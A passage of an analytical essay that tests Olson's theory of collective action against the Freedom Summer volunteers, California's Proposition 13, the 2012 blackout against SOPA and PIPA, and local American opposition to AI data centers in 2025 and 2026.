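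Other organizations shared the burden of protest with the students. The NAACP gave legal help and money once protests were under way, and CORE led boycotts of the same chain stores in the North. Local conditions also affected what protests could achieve. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) reexamined the 334 cities and found that businesses were more likely to desegregate where white opposition was weak and where the movement's supporters had economic leverage.

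### Freedom Summer

In 1964 the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which came out of the sit-ins, recruited volunteers to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. More than 1,000 went, most of them white students from well-off Northern families, according to Publishers Weekly's *Freedom Summer*. Within ten days, segregationists had murdered three participants. By the end of the summer another had died and hundreds more had endured beatings, bombings or arrests, according to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict.

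The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms and, in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who withdrew before leaving. The applicants had filled in the forms beforehand, so their experiences in Mississippi could not have influenced their answers, which is an advantage over the survey of sit-in participants.

Those who went belonged to more organizations than those who stayed away, had done more civil rights work, and had stronger and more numerous ties to other volunteers, but their convictions were little different. McAdam wrote in his later book that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" (quoted in Milan 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). He thought that attitudes make people willing to act and that social ties put them in a position to do so.

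Conviction may still have been important, because the study compared only people who had applied to spend a dangerous summer in Mississippi. It left out the millions of students who did not care enough to apply. Similarly, height may not predict who scores most among professional basketball players, although it strongly affects who becomes one. Among the applicants, who already shared a strong conviction, ties seem to have distinguished those who went from those who withdrew.

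It is also hard to say what effect the ties had. A volunteer with friends in the project might have been ashamed to let them down, which would be a social incentive in Olson's sense. But friends could also have calmed her fears, helped persuade her parents or made her more certain that the cause was right. Or she might have had activist friends because she was more committed than her form showed. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later found that the volunteers' sense of who they were mattered, as did the organizations they belonged to. The Hong Kong experiment in which students were paid to march is better evidence that companions help sustain protest, because chance determined how many of a student's classmates received the same offer, though the risks there were far smaller.

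### Whether social incentives explain too much

Montgomery's congregations fit Olson's description of a federated group, made of small units whose members know each other, so his defenders can count the boycott as a success for his theory. Olson left moral incentives out of his own explanations, but later scholars use a list of incentives that includes the inner feeling of doing right. Pamela Oliver (2004), in *Collective action theory*, traces this list to the political scientist James Q. Wilson. An analyst who uses it can always say that a woman who walked to work felt enough moral satisfaction and that a neighbour who took the bus did not, so no boycott, however large, could count against the theory.

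The social part of the explanation can avoid this charge by making predictions that could fail. If reputation kept people off the buses, boycotts should hold better where others can see who breaks them and where people expect to remain neighbours. If personal ties matter, ties recorded beforehand, as McAdam recorded them, should predict who acts later. Montgomery is consistent with the first prediction, though one city without a comparison is weak support. Freedom Summer bears out the second.

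Even a testable theory of social pressure does not explain why the pressure favoured protest. Neighbours can also shun someone whose protest puts everyone's job at risk, and for many years Black Southerners had good reason to fear such people. The same kind of incentive helped to preserve segregation, because white Southerners who disliked it faced their neighbours' disapproval if they said so. Boycotters earned respect in Montgomery because many people there already thought the boycott was right. Social incentives could spread that conviction to the half-hearted and make it harder to give up, but they depended on some people caring about the collective good to begin with.

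Participants in the civil rights movement often did not reason as Olson's theory requires. Oliver notes that participants in movements tend to reject the free-rider argument and credit themselves with the influence the group would have if everyone acted as they did. They also often say that taking part required great sacrifice, while people who stayed home think the participants were just having fun. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people join because the private rewards outweigh the sacrifices.

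Much of Olson's theory therefore holds in Montgomery if social incentives are counted, since observers could see the social pressure there and it applied to thousands of people who stood to gain. Social incentives explain much less about Freedom Summer. Most of the volunteers were white Northerners who would gain little from Black Mississippians' right to vote, and many had to leave their neighbours to go. Their friends may have kept them from backing out, but the natural explanation for why they applied is concern for other people. Calling that concern a selective incentive would save the theory only by making it impossible to refute. Olson himself had doubted that his theory was much use for such causes, and he seems to have been right in this case.

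## California's Proposition 13 in 1978

Olson counted taxpayers among the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence, and he used property owners who want a tax rebate to illustrate his argument. In June 1978, 13 years after his book appeared, Californians voted almost two to one for Proposition 13, which cut the state's property taxes by more than half. It reached the ballot as an *initiative*, a proposed law that goes to a public vote if enough citizens sign a petition. Most supporters only had to sign their names and vote, which took much less effort than walking to work for a year, as the Montgomery boycotters had done.

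The measure capped the property tax at 1 percent of a property's assessed value. The average rate had been 2.67 percent, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Common Claims About Proposition 13* (2016). It also rolled assessments back to their 1975–76 level and let them rise by no more than 2 percent a year until the property changed hands, when the new owner would pay tax on the purchase price. It required two-thirds of voters to approve local taxes for a particular purpose, such as parks, and two-thirds of the legislature to approve state tax increases. The legislative rule still governs California's tax politics, according to the Hoover Institution's *What is Prop 13?*

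A homeowner might have paid the average property tax rate on a house worth $40,000 in 1975 and $64,000 in 1978. California exempted the first $7,000 of the house's value because the owner lived there.

| | 1975 | 1978, old rules | 1978, Proposition 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | $40,000 | $64,000 | $64,000 |
| Assessed value, less the exemption | $33,000 | $57,000 | $35,448 |
| Tax rate | 2.67% | 2.67% | 1% |
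| Tax | $881 | $1,522 | $354 |

The owner saves $1,168 a year, about $950 of it from the lower rate and the rest from the rollback. Houses in southern California often cost more. Lo (1990) estimates in *Small Property Versus Big Government* that homeowners there who had owned their homes for at least three years saved an average of almost $2,000 a year.

### The end of an informal tax break

For decades, county assessors had valued houses well below their market price. In Los Angeles in the early 1960s, they assessed homes at about 21 percent of market value and businesses at about 45 percent. In San Francisco, the average for single-family homes was 9 percent. Assessors were elected and wanted homeowners' votes, so homeowners did not have to organize to get this favour.

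In 1965 the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained documents showing that companies had given money to the city assessor's campaign in return for lower tax bills. The legislature responded the next year by requiring assessors to value all property at 25 percent of its market price. The law's sponsors thought it would make business pay more, but only a small minority of San Francisco companies had bought favours, and most had been taxed on far more than 25 percent of their property's market price. The reform therefore cut taxes for business and more than doubled the assessments of many homeowners, some of whom put bumper stickers on their cars reading "Bring Back the Crooked Assessor".

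The sociologist Isaac Martin made this reform central to his explanation in *The Permanent Tax Revolt* (2008). He argued that low assessments had worked like a hidden social program, protecting people's homes from the housing market, and that homeowners revolted when modern assessment removed that protection. In his account, they were defending a long-standing government benefit, not seeking smaller government in general.

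The reform did the most damage once house prices began rising quickly. By 1977 the price of an existing home in Los Angeles was rising by about 20 percent a year, and the county used computers to revalue 800,000 houses. Statewide, assessments of owner-occupied homes rose 111 percent between 1975 and 1978, while those of commercial, industrial and agricultural property rose 26 percent. The share of all property taxes paid on single-family homes rose from 32 percent in 1974 to 42 percent in 1978.

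These tax increases were unusually easy to organize against. Assessors tended to revalue most of a town in the same year, so neighbours learned of their increases at the same time. Many homeowners paid the tax in two large cheques, whereas consumers never get a bill for what the sugar program adds to the price of sugar.

### Twenty years of failure

Even so, the revolt took a long time to succeed. Thousands of homeowners attended protest rallies in 1957, but Lo estimates that the movement had at most about 15,000 supporters in any year of the 1950s and 1960s. Philip Watson, the Los Angeles assessor, put tax-cutting initiatives on the ballot in 1968 and 1972, and voters rejected both. In 1972, volunteers gathered 461,000 signatures for a measure by Howard Jarvis, a retired businessman, and activists collected close to half a million in 1976 and again in 1977, but each time they had too few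 to qualify for the ballot.

Later in 1977, Jarvis began working with Paul Gann, who ran People's Advocate, a citizens' group in Sacramento. Jarvis's network, the United Organizations of Taxpayers, was strongest around Los Angeles. Their petition for Proposition 13 drew about 1.5 million signatures, roughly three times the number required. Volunteers gathered almost all of them, and the drive cost only $28,000.

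Many volunteers came through homeowners' associations, which had formed earlier to fight freeways, apartment buildings and aircraft noise. These associations helped the tax revolt in some of the ways that churches had helped the Montgomery bus boycott. Homeowners and local businesses in three San Fernando Valley communities collected half the signatures needed statewide.

The state government also unintentionally helped the campaign. It had a surplus of about $4 billion while homeowners struggled with their property tax bills, yet the legislature had failed four years in a row to agree on relief. Legislators finally put a smaller cut for homeowners on the same ballot, but voters rejected it. Just before the election, Los Angeles County announced that assessments would rise by another 17.5 percent.

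The surplus made a large tax cut look almost free. In *Tax Revolt: Something for Nothing in California* (1982), the political scientists David Sears and Jack Citrin used statewide surveys to show that most people wanted lower taxes without cuts to services other than welfare. Many thought the government could waste less instead. They were partly right that services could survive, at least at first, because the Tax Policy Center notes that the surplus made up for some of the lost revenue.

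Sears and Citrin found that self-interest affected opinions about Proposition 13 more than it affects most political opinions, although distrust of government and hostility to racial minorities also mattered. According to figures in Lo, 83 percent of homeowners who expected their property tax bills to rise by more than $600 voted for the measure, compared with 48 percent of those who expected no increase. Owners in the second group would also have received a large tax cut, so the prospect of a loss apparently influenced voters more than the size of the gain.

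Mound's *Take the Rich off Welfare* traces the tax revolt to anger about unfair taxes in the 1960s, shared by people of different races, classes and parties. It argues that activists on the left were the first to mobilize that anger.

### What it cost to take part

The initiative process changes the participation condition mainly by lowering *c*, the cost of taking part. Suppose a homeowner expects to save $2,000 in the first year, and the petition needs 500,000 signatures. In Battaglini and Palfrey's model, her chance of being decisive is at best around 1/√500,000, or 1 in 700, so her signature would be worth nearly $3 to her. But this assumes she can predict the total very closely. If she knows only that it will fall between zero and a million, her chance is one in a million and the signature is worth a fifth of a cent.

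Signing the petition for Proposition 13 took perhaps a minute when it was outside the supermarket, and voting on the measure took even less for anyone already at the polls to choose candidates for governor. When acting takes so little effort, a mild preference is enough. The secret ballot removes most social rewards and penalties, but hardly any are needed. Olson himself said that people will make sacrifices too small to notice, so the 4.3 million votes for a tax cut do not contradict him.

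The volunteers are harder to explain. If each gathered 20 signatures an hour, they gave 75,000 hours in total, or about 36 years of full-time work. A volunteer who gave 40 hours would have added 800 names to a petition that ended up with about a million more than it needed. After several failed drives, she could not have predicted that surplus, but she would still have had little chance of tipping the result. She may have enjoyed her neighbours' thanks, the company or the chance to act on her anger. At 40 hours each, the work would have taken fewer than 2,000 volunteers, or about one Californian in 12,000, so the process allowed a small number of unusually committed people to use the weak support of millions.

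Proposition 13 also spared property owners the need for a permanent lobby. A group that wins a tax cut from legislators must keep lobbying to defend it, but Proposition 13 amended the state constitution, so only another public vote could repeal it.

Easy participation did not make success likely. Walters reports in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes* that California has cleared 2,194 initiatives to collect signatures since 1911. Of these, 410 reached the ballot and 141 became law, not counting those of 2026. A study of Proposition 13 alone would make the process look far more favourable to ordinary citizens than it usually is.

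### Who gained and who paid for the campaign

California's homeowners numbered in the millions, so they were a latent group in Olson's sense. But each of them had a good deal at stake. A saving of $2,000 is more than 200 times what the sugar program costs a consumer in a year.

Some property owners had much more at stake. Between 1978 and 1983, homeowners received 36 percent of the tax reduction, and landlords, farmers and businesses received the rest. Southern California Edison, an electricity company, saved $54 million in 1979. Five hours of those savings would have covered the cost of the signature drive. Under Olson's condition, California's property owners would therefore be a privileged group.

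Edison's president instead chaired the campaign against Proposition 13, and the company gave $25,000. Bank of America gave the same amount, although the measure would cut its own property tax from $24 million to $13 million. Large business contributions to the opposing side came to $652,000, while most of the money in favour came from individuals who gave less than $1,000. Lo reports that the two sides spent roughly the same in total.

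The companies had a reason to oppose Proposition 13. The California Taxpayers' Association, a lobby run by executives of large firms, expected that voters would soon take the tax cut away from business and that the legislature would impose new business taxes to replace the lost revenue. Its members therefore expected to gain much less than their first tax bill would suggest, and may even have expected to lose. They were wrong about what voters would do, but their opposition makes it hard to explain the measure's victory by their large stakes.

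Smaller business interests did help. Local shopkeepers and estate agents joined the campaign in many suburbs, and Jarvis worked for an association of Los Angeles apartment owners. The landlords' support fits the by-product theory, since they were paying an organization that already existed for other purposes.

It remains puzzling that angry homeowners backed a measure that gave most of the tax savings to others. Lo calculates that, for the same cost, the state could have abolished the property tax on every owner-occupied home and still had $1.5 billion for renters. Some protesters in middle-income suburbs had wanted oil companies to pay for homeowners' relief. But the movement gained strength when wealthier suburbs joined in the 1970s, bringing professional skills and close ties to local business. Homeowners and business owners there could agree on a tax cut for all property. Millions of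 voters could then approve or reject the measure but not amend it.

### School funding as a rival explanation

The economist William Fischel gave a different explanation in a 1989 article and in *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001). He argued that homeowners will accept a high property tax if it buys good local schools, because good schools raise house prices. In *Serrano v. Priest*, decided in 1971 and upheld in 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled that a child's schooling must not depend on the district's property wealth. As the state moved to equalize spending, owners in rich districts could no longer buy much better schools with higher taxes. On Fischel's view, the property tax had become a pure loss to them, so they voted to cut it. This would explain why voters rejected Watson's limit in 1972 but accepted a stricter one in 1978.

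In 2003, the legal scholars Kirk Stark and Jonathan Zasloff re-examined the voting and disputed the link between school wealth and support for the measure. Martin also found little evidence for that link in survey data. Fischel defended his explanation in a reply to Stark and Zasloff.

The change between 1972 and 1978 is weak evidence for Fischel's theory, because house prices soared and the state built up its surplus over the same years. Rich school districts were also often where assessments rose fastest, so the two causes are hard to separate. Protests had begun long before *Serrano*, and Massachusetts passed a severe property-tax limit in 1980, 13 years before its courts ordered a change in school finance. None of this rules out a smaller effect in some districts.

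Lo's interviews give some support to the wider idea that people resist a tax when the benefits go elsewhere. Activists on the wealthy Palos Verdes peninsula complained less about schools than about the county, which they accused of spending their money on welfare and immigrants in the inner city. Their towns could levy low taxes for local amenities, but the county's rate was about four times that of one of the towns.

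### Defending and copying the measure

The limit on assessments gave long-time owners a larger tax saving to defend each year. In 2014, Bay Area homeowners of similar age and income, with houses of similar value, paid from $1,350 to $7,500 in property tax, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Jarvis's followers also built a permanent organization, now called the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association, although the law did not need one to stay in force.

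The association faced a serious challenge in 2020 from Proposition 15, which would have taxed most commercial property on its current market value without changing the taxes on homes. That exemption should have given homeowners less reason to oppose it, but nearly 52 percent of voters rejected it, according to AP's *California voters reject revamp to property tax system* (2020). Business by then firmly defended the tax limits it had once opposed, and chambers of commerce fought the proposal. Webster, in *Smart California voters sent a message with Prop. 15*, puts the cost of the campaign at more than $139 million.

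The association was less successful when it tried to extend the limits. Proposition 43, on the November 2026 ballot, would have required a two-thirds vote for local special taxes proposed by citizens as well as those proposed by governments. Supporters raised almost $15 million, nearly $10 million of it from the California Business Roundtable's political committee (CalMatters, *Prop. 43 would make special taxes harder to pass*, 2026). The Roundtable had opposed Proposition 13 in 1978. The association's own committee gave $1.5 million (Streetsblog California, *California Needs More Ways to Fund Transit, Not Fewer*, 2026). Voters rejected the measure (CBS News, *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*).

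At the same election, Californians also rejected a one-time tax on billionaires. A committee against it raised more than $333 million, and opponents outspent supporters ten to one, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Signing a petition and voting still take little effort, but persuading an electorate of many millions can be very expensive, which favours people with large individual stakes.

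Fox (2025) observes in *A Defense of the Much-Maligned Property Tax* that another rise in house prices, during the Covid-19 pandemic, brought property taxes back into politics outside California. In November 2025, Texans approved large tax breaks for homeowners and businesses. They also rejected more than half of the tax increases proposed by cities and school districts, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas voters said no to property tax hikes this week* (2025). Between 2006 and 2019, Texas voters had approved 80 percent of school districts' requests for higher rates.

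Statewide property-tax measures had mixed results in November 2026. Ownwell's *What the 2026 midterm election results mean for your property taxes*, an analysis by a property-tax firm, reports from unofficial counts that about 62 percent of Florida's voters approved the largest measure, just above the 60 percent required. The measure raises the homestead exemption from non-school taxes from $50,000 to $250,000 by 2028. Louisiana approved relief for older homeowners and some veterans' surviving spouses, and Tennessee, which had no state property tax, banned one. Oklahoma and Wyoming rejected tighter caps or new exemptions, even though voters across the country had approved 45 of 58 statewide property-tax measures between 2020 and 2025.

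## The 2012 internet blackout against SOPA and PIPA

In January 2012, internet users wanted to stop two copyright bills. The House was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, known as SOPA, and the Senate had a similar bill called the PROTECT IP Act, or PIPA. Unlike the Californians who voted for Proposition 13, internet users couldn't change the law themselves and could only complain to Congress, which was free to ignore them. Each bill had support in both parties and the backing of some of the strongest lobbies in the United States. Congressional leaders shelved both bills two days after Wikipedia shut down its English edition in protest.

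The bills targeted foreign websites that American courts could not easily reach. Under a 1998 law, a site had to remove a song or film when the owner complained, but nobody had to block whole sites. SOPA would have let the Justice Department ask a court to order internet providers to block a foreign site, search engines to stop linking to it, and payment companies and advertising networks to stop doing business with it. Copyright owners could themselves have sought orders against the payment companies and advertising networks. PIPA would have granted similar powers. Critics feared that courts would silence lawful sites because of what a few users had posted. Engineers warned that blocking would damage the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into the numerical address of its computer.

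Film studios, record companies, several entertainment unions and the US Chamber of Commerce backed the bills. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved PIPA unanimously in May 2011, and in December the House committee published a list of 142 organizations that supported SOPA. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) point out in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* that copyright industries had long settled the law by bargaining with one another, while users were mostly absent. Olson would have expected this, since a studio had millions of dollars at stake and a user stood to lose perhaps a few favourite websites.

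### January 18, 2012

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon delayed PIPA with a *hold*, a notice that he would obstruct it, so its supporters needed 60 of the 100 senators. The supporters planned a vote for January 24. On January 10 the discussion site Reddit announced that it would go offline on the 18th, and Wikipedia's editors chose to join in a decision that involved more than 2,000 of them. For 24 hours, readers of the English Wikipedia saw a black page where they could look up their representatives in Congress. Google stayed open but covered its logo and linked to a petition.

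Most figures for the size of the protest came from organizations that took part in it. The main exception is a count by ProPublica, a non-profit news organization, which tracked what members of Congress said publicly about the bills.

| Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Websites taking part | More than 115,000 | Organizers |
| Views of Wikipedia's blackout page | 162 million | Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia |
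| Lookups of representatives by US readers | 8 million | Wikimedia Foundation |
| Signatures on Google's petition | 7 million | Google |
| Members of Congress in favour, January 18 and 19 | 80, then 65 | ProPublica |
| Members of Congress against, January 18 and 19 | 31, then 101 | ProPublica |

Some reports overstated these figures. Ars Technica's *SOPA protest by the numbers* (2012) reported that Wikipedia had reached 162 million people, but according to The Signpost (2012), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, readers had opened the page 162 million times, and the same person could open it more than once. An outside researcher told eWeek that Wikipedia's main page had more visitors in the first 12 hours of the blackout than in the same hours of the previous day, which confirms that interest rose but doesn't confirm the total.

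Nobody seems to know how many people contacted Congress. Ars Technica presumed the eight million lookups had led to tens or hundreds of thousands of calls. MarTech's *SOPA Stats* mentioned hundreds of calls, while Benkler and colleagues wrote that several million people phoned or emailed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that opposed the bills, said it alone had helped people send more than a million emails. The number was certainly large, because the Senate's website could not cope with everyone trying to use its contact forms.

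The change in Congress is better documented. Opponents rose by 70 in a day and supporters fell by 15, so most of the new opponents had probably taken no public position before. At least four senators who had co-sponsored PIPA dropped it by that night, according to a Washington Post count that MarTech cites. They included Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had helped introduce the Senate's first version of the bill in 2010.

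Support for the bills had begun to weaken before the blackout. A few days earlier, their sponsors had offered to drop or postpone DNS blocking, and on January 14 the White House said it did not support the legislation as written. Some members of Congress may have been looking for a reason to withdraw their support, but without the protest it is hard to explain why so many did so on the same day.

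### How opposition spread

Benkler and colleagues traced the argument over the bills from September 2010 to the end of January 2012. They searched news sites and blogs for the bills' names, then had a program follow the links in each story until it found no new ones, which produced 9,757 stories. They measured a site's prominence by the number of links it received from the other sites, and mapped the links for each week or month. They also read many of the stories and talked to people who had taken part.

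| Period | Sites that stood out | Size of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2010, first Senate bill | CNET, Wired and Techdirt, then EFF | About 30 sources in September, nearly 100 by the end of November |
| May 2011, PIPA introduced | Ars Technica, Techdirt, CNET, EFF, Public Knowledge | 76 sources in the month |
| Mid-November 2011, after SOPA's introduction | American Censorship, a campaign site; Tumblr | More than 160 sources in a week |
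| Late December 2011 | Reddit | More than 500 stories a week |
| January 16–23, 2012 | Wikipedia, Reddit and Google, alongside the earlier sites | More than 3,000 stories in a week |

Specialist technology sites and small campaign groups thus argued the issue for more than a year before the largest sites made it widely known. Over the whole period, Techdirt, a technology-policy blog, received 337 links, more than any other site. The New York Times received 78 and Google 64.

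Larger sites also passed on the work of smaller ones. Supporters of the bills often claimed that piracy cost the American economy $58 billion a year. In January 2012 Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a rebuttal. Few sites linked to it directly, but Techdirt and EFF picked it up, and Reddit users spread Techdirt's account. Discussion on Reddit also led to action. On December 22, 2011, one user proposed a boycott of Go Daddy, a company that registers website names, because it supported SOPA. Go Daddy withdrew its support the next day.

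The study has important limitations. A link shows that another writer noticed a story, but not how many people read it. A notice on Google's home page could reach millions without any blogger linking to it. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter, private email and meetings, so Google's lobbying would hardly appear in it, however extensive it was. Benkler had also argued for years that the internet lets ordinary people shape public debate, so he was testing a theory he already favoured.

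### Cheap clicks or a few large sites

On one reading of the blackout, millions of users with tiny stakes beat a concentrated industry because taking part took almost no effort. If each of the eight million lookups took two minutes, the total was about 267,000 hours, more than three times as long as Proposition 13's volunteers probably spent gathering signatures, but no individual had to give more than a few minutes. A mild dislike of the bills was therefore enough to satisfy the participation condition, just as a mild preference was enough for signing a petition outside a supermarket.

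But signing a petition had taken just as little effort in 2010, when one by the campaign group Demand Progress drew about 300,000 signatures without stopping anything. Marketplace's *Wikipedia gets big numbers on dark day* (2012) reports Google's claim that three million people had signed various petitions before January 18. On that day Google collected 4.5 million signatures by early afternoon in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wikipedia* (2012). The difference was that the most popular sites on the internet were now asking people to sign.

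Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) recounts that many commentators in Washington concluded that Google, Wikipedia or some other large player had led the fight, a view it disputes. On this reading, the large sites were a privileged group in Olson's sense, with enough at stake to protect everybody. They also did not have to pay for publicity, which Olson thought an unorganized group could not afford, because Wikipedia already had an audience. At an assumed price of $10 per thousand views, an advertiser would have paid $1.6 million for the exposure Wikipedia gave the cause on its own pages.

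This reading fits Google, which earned its money from search and advertising, better than Wikipedia, which sold nothing. The people who voted to black out Wikipedia were mostly unpaid volunteers. Like the Black churches of Montgomery and the homeowners' associations of California, Wikipedia had existed for other reasons before it joined a political fight. The companies' money and lobbying also weren't enough to defeat the bills. In November 2011 Google, Facebook, Twitter and others wrote to Congress against the bills, and internet companies paid for full-page newspaper advertisements, but the bills still had far more declared supporters than opponents on the morning of the blackout.

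The large sites seem to have taken on the work of informing and organizing people, while users supplied the pressure that frightened legislators. The sites were closer to the critical mass that Oliver and Marwell described than to a privileged group, but they needed millions of other people to act as well.

### Later campaigns in Europe and the United States

The campaign against the European Union's copyright directive shows that easy participation is not enough to win. The directive's most disputed article makes sites such as YouTube responsible for what users upload unless they try to obtain licences and keep out works that owners have identified. Critics expected this to force sites to use automatic filters. About five million people signed a petition against it, Google campaigned against it, the German Wikipedia closed for a day, and tens of thousands marched in German cities. The European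 Parliament adopted the directive in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274.

Opponents had come close to winning. In July 2018 the Parliament voted by 318 to 278 to reopen the text, which looked like a repeat of SOPA's defeat. Supporters revised it and won a second vote ten weeks later. The final version exempted non-profit encyclopedias, which reduced the threat to Wikipedia. In March 2019 a motion that would have allowed a separate vote on the disputed article failed by five votes. European publishers and musicians had also organized well. Voters mostly choose members of the European Parliament from party lists, so members may worry less than American legislators about a flood of calls from home.

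The fight over *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular sites, is a better test of how much large companies can achieve. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, adopted strong rules after a campaign that included a day of online protest. In 2017 its new majority proposed to repeal them. Google, Facebook, Amazon and thousands of smaller sites joined another day of protest, though none of those three companies shut down its site. The FCC received millions of comments, many of them forged, and repealed the rules that December by three votes to two. The Senate voted in 2018 to restore them, but the House did not. The FCC brought the rules back in 2024, and an appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

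Commissioners do not stand for election, so angry callers could not threaten their jobs. A blackout can show politicians that many people are angry, but it only works if the politicians have reason to care. This was clearer in Russia, where the lower house of parliament passed an internet restriction bill on July 11, 2012, the day after the Russian Wikipedia went dark to protest against it.

### Blocking a bill and keeping it blocked

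Benkler and colleagues warned that the American victory might be hard to repeat because opponents only had to stop one particular bill in a system with many veto points. A bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, then get past the president. If opponents have a 30 percent chance of stopping it at each of these five points, independently of the others, it becomes law only 17 percent of the time. A campaign to get a new law through Congress would face the same odds. The FCC, by contrast, could repeal its rules with a single commission vote.

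The advantage shrinks when a bill's supporters can try again, because they need to win only once. If they bring the same bill back five times and the odds stay the same, the chance that opponents stop it every time is only about 40 percent. Studios have salaried lobbyists who can wait for a better moment, whereas users must notice each new bill, understand it and be willing to protest again. In laboratory experiments, players who gave generously in the first round had mostly stopped by the tenth.

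People also agree more easily on what to reject than on what should replace it. Demand Progress, on the left, worked with Don't Censor the Net, on the right, because both wanted the bills to fail. Wyden and Representative Darrell Issa offered an alternative piracy bill in December 2011, but no mass movement formed to pass it. In 2012 Fight for the Future, one of the groups behind the American Censorship site, tried to build something permanent by launching the Internet Defense League, a network of sites that agreed to spread future warnings. The League had 30,000 members by 2013, but it did not save net neutrality.

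Still, the blackout had a lasting effect. Site blocking was off the agenda in Congress for 13 years, according to Van der Sar, in *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill*. Memory of the protest probably substituted in part for a permanent lobby. In January 2025 Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had been one of SOPA's leading opponents in the House, introduced a new blocking bill. Issa, who had co-written the 2011 alternative, filed his own in September 2026. Ten days later Lofgren joined senators from both parties in sponsoring the DEFEND IP Act, announced in Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

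Both of the 2026 bills would let copyright owners ask a federal court to declare a foreign site a piracy site and then to order internet providers and large DNS services to block it. Issa's bill would also cover large providers of *virtual private networks* (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through other computers and can be used to get around blocks (Van der Sar, *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries*). The DEFEND IP Act leaves out companies that offer only VPNs. The act would protect providers from lawsuits when they obey an order in good faith and let them seek some of their costs from copyright owners (Van der Sar, *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers*). Neither bill orders search engines or payment companies to act, as SOPA would have done, so fewer companies have a reason to resist.

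The film and record industries support the DEFEND IP Act, and some groups that opposed SOPA are fighting both bills. EFF attacked both bills on the same day, in Trendacosta (2026), *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*, and Mullin (2026), *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*. Public Knowledge objects that an order to a global DNS service could also block a site for people outside the United States.

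Both bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first. Issa is retiring and Senator Thom Tillis, who led the DEFEND IP Act in the Senate, did not seek re-election, so neither can reintroduce his bill. But the industry can look for new sponsors in the next Congress. The November elections gave Lofgren's party, the Democrats, majorities in both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

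## American opposition to AI data centers in 2025 and 2026

Opponents of SOPA had to persuade Congress, but opponents of a data center, a building full of computers that store data or run AI models, can often appeal to a city council whose members live nearby. In 2025 and 2026, so many Americans did this that separate disputes over zoning and permits became a national issue. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers and favoured limits in 40 of them.

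Most of the disputes concern *hyperscale* data centers, the very large ones that companies build for AI. According to WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026), a company wanted to build a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Cave City, a small tourist town in Kentucky. It would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces.

### From permit disputes to a national campaign

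Residents often learned of a project when it was nearly settled. The mayor of Harwood, North Dakota, signed a non-disclosure agreement with the developer, and a resident told reporters that construction began 21 days after the announcement (Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*). In Clarksville, Arkansas, opposition began only after developers started clearing trees (Platt 2026, *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center*). Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) traces much of the national movement to Memphis. Black-led groups there, including Memphis Community Against Pollution, challenged the pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

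Most of the groups are local, but some help people in other towns. Conserve Ohio, which has members from both parties, backed charter amendments against hyperscale data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). An Alabama group, Protect Oxmoor, published 17 accounts of communities that had resisted successfully. On July 18, 2026, opponents held protests at a reported 142 sites in 42 states, but turnout at some was weak, so the number of sites is a poor measure of how many people took part.

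The number of projects that opponents have stopped is uncertain. S&P Global, a financial data company, counted more than 145 that developers had delayed or canceled by early August 2026, according to Head Topics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. More Than Just Parks, a non-profit group, has mapped hundreds that it says community opposition halted or delayed (KVNF's *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026)). Both counts include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. Some canceled projects might have failed even without opposition.

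Governments began to impose *moratoria*, temporary bans that give officials time to write rules. Denver passed a one-year moratorium and Minneapolis a six-month one in May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). By then, legislators in at least 11 states had proposed moratoria (Ohio Manufacturers’ Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026)). New York has one, but Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium. MultiState, a government-relations firm, reported that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures instead.

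### The votes of November 3, 2026

Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, published the most detailed count. The table regroups the figures from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What the measure would do | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Approved |
| Impose a six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
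| Apply zoning rules to areas without them | 2 | Approved |
| Require a public vote on certain large developments | 2 | Approved |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Approved |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezone land for a data center | 4 | Rejected |
| Allow data centers on an area of city land | 1 | Rejected |
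| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Add reviews for large projects (Harwood) | 1 | Rejected |

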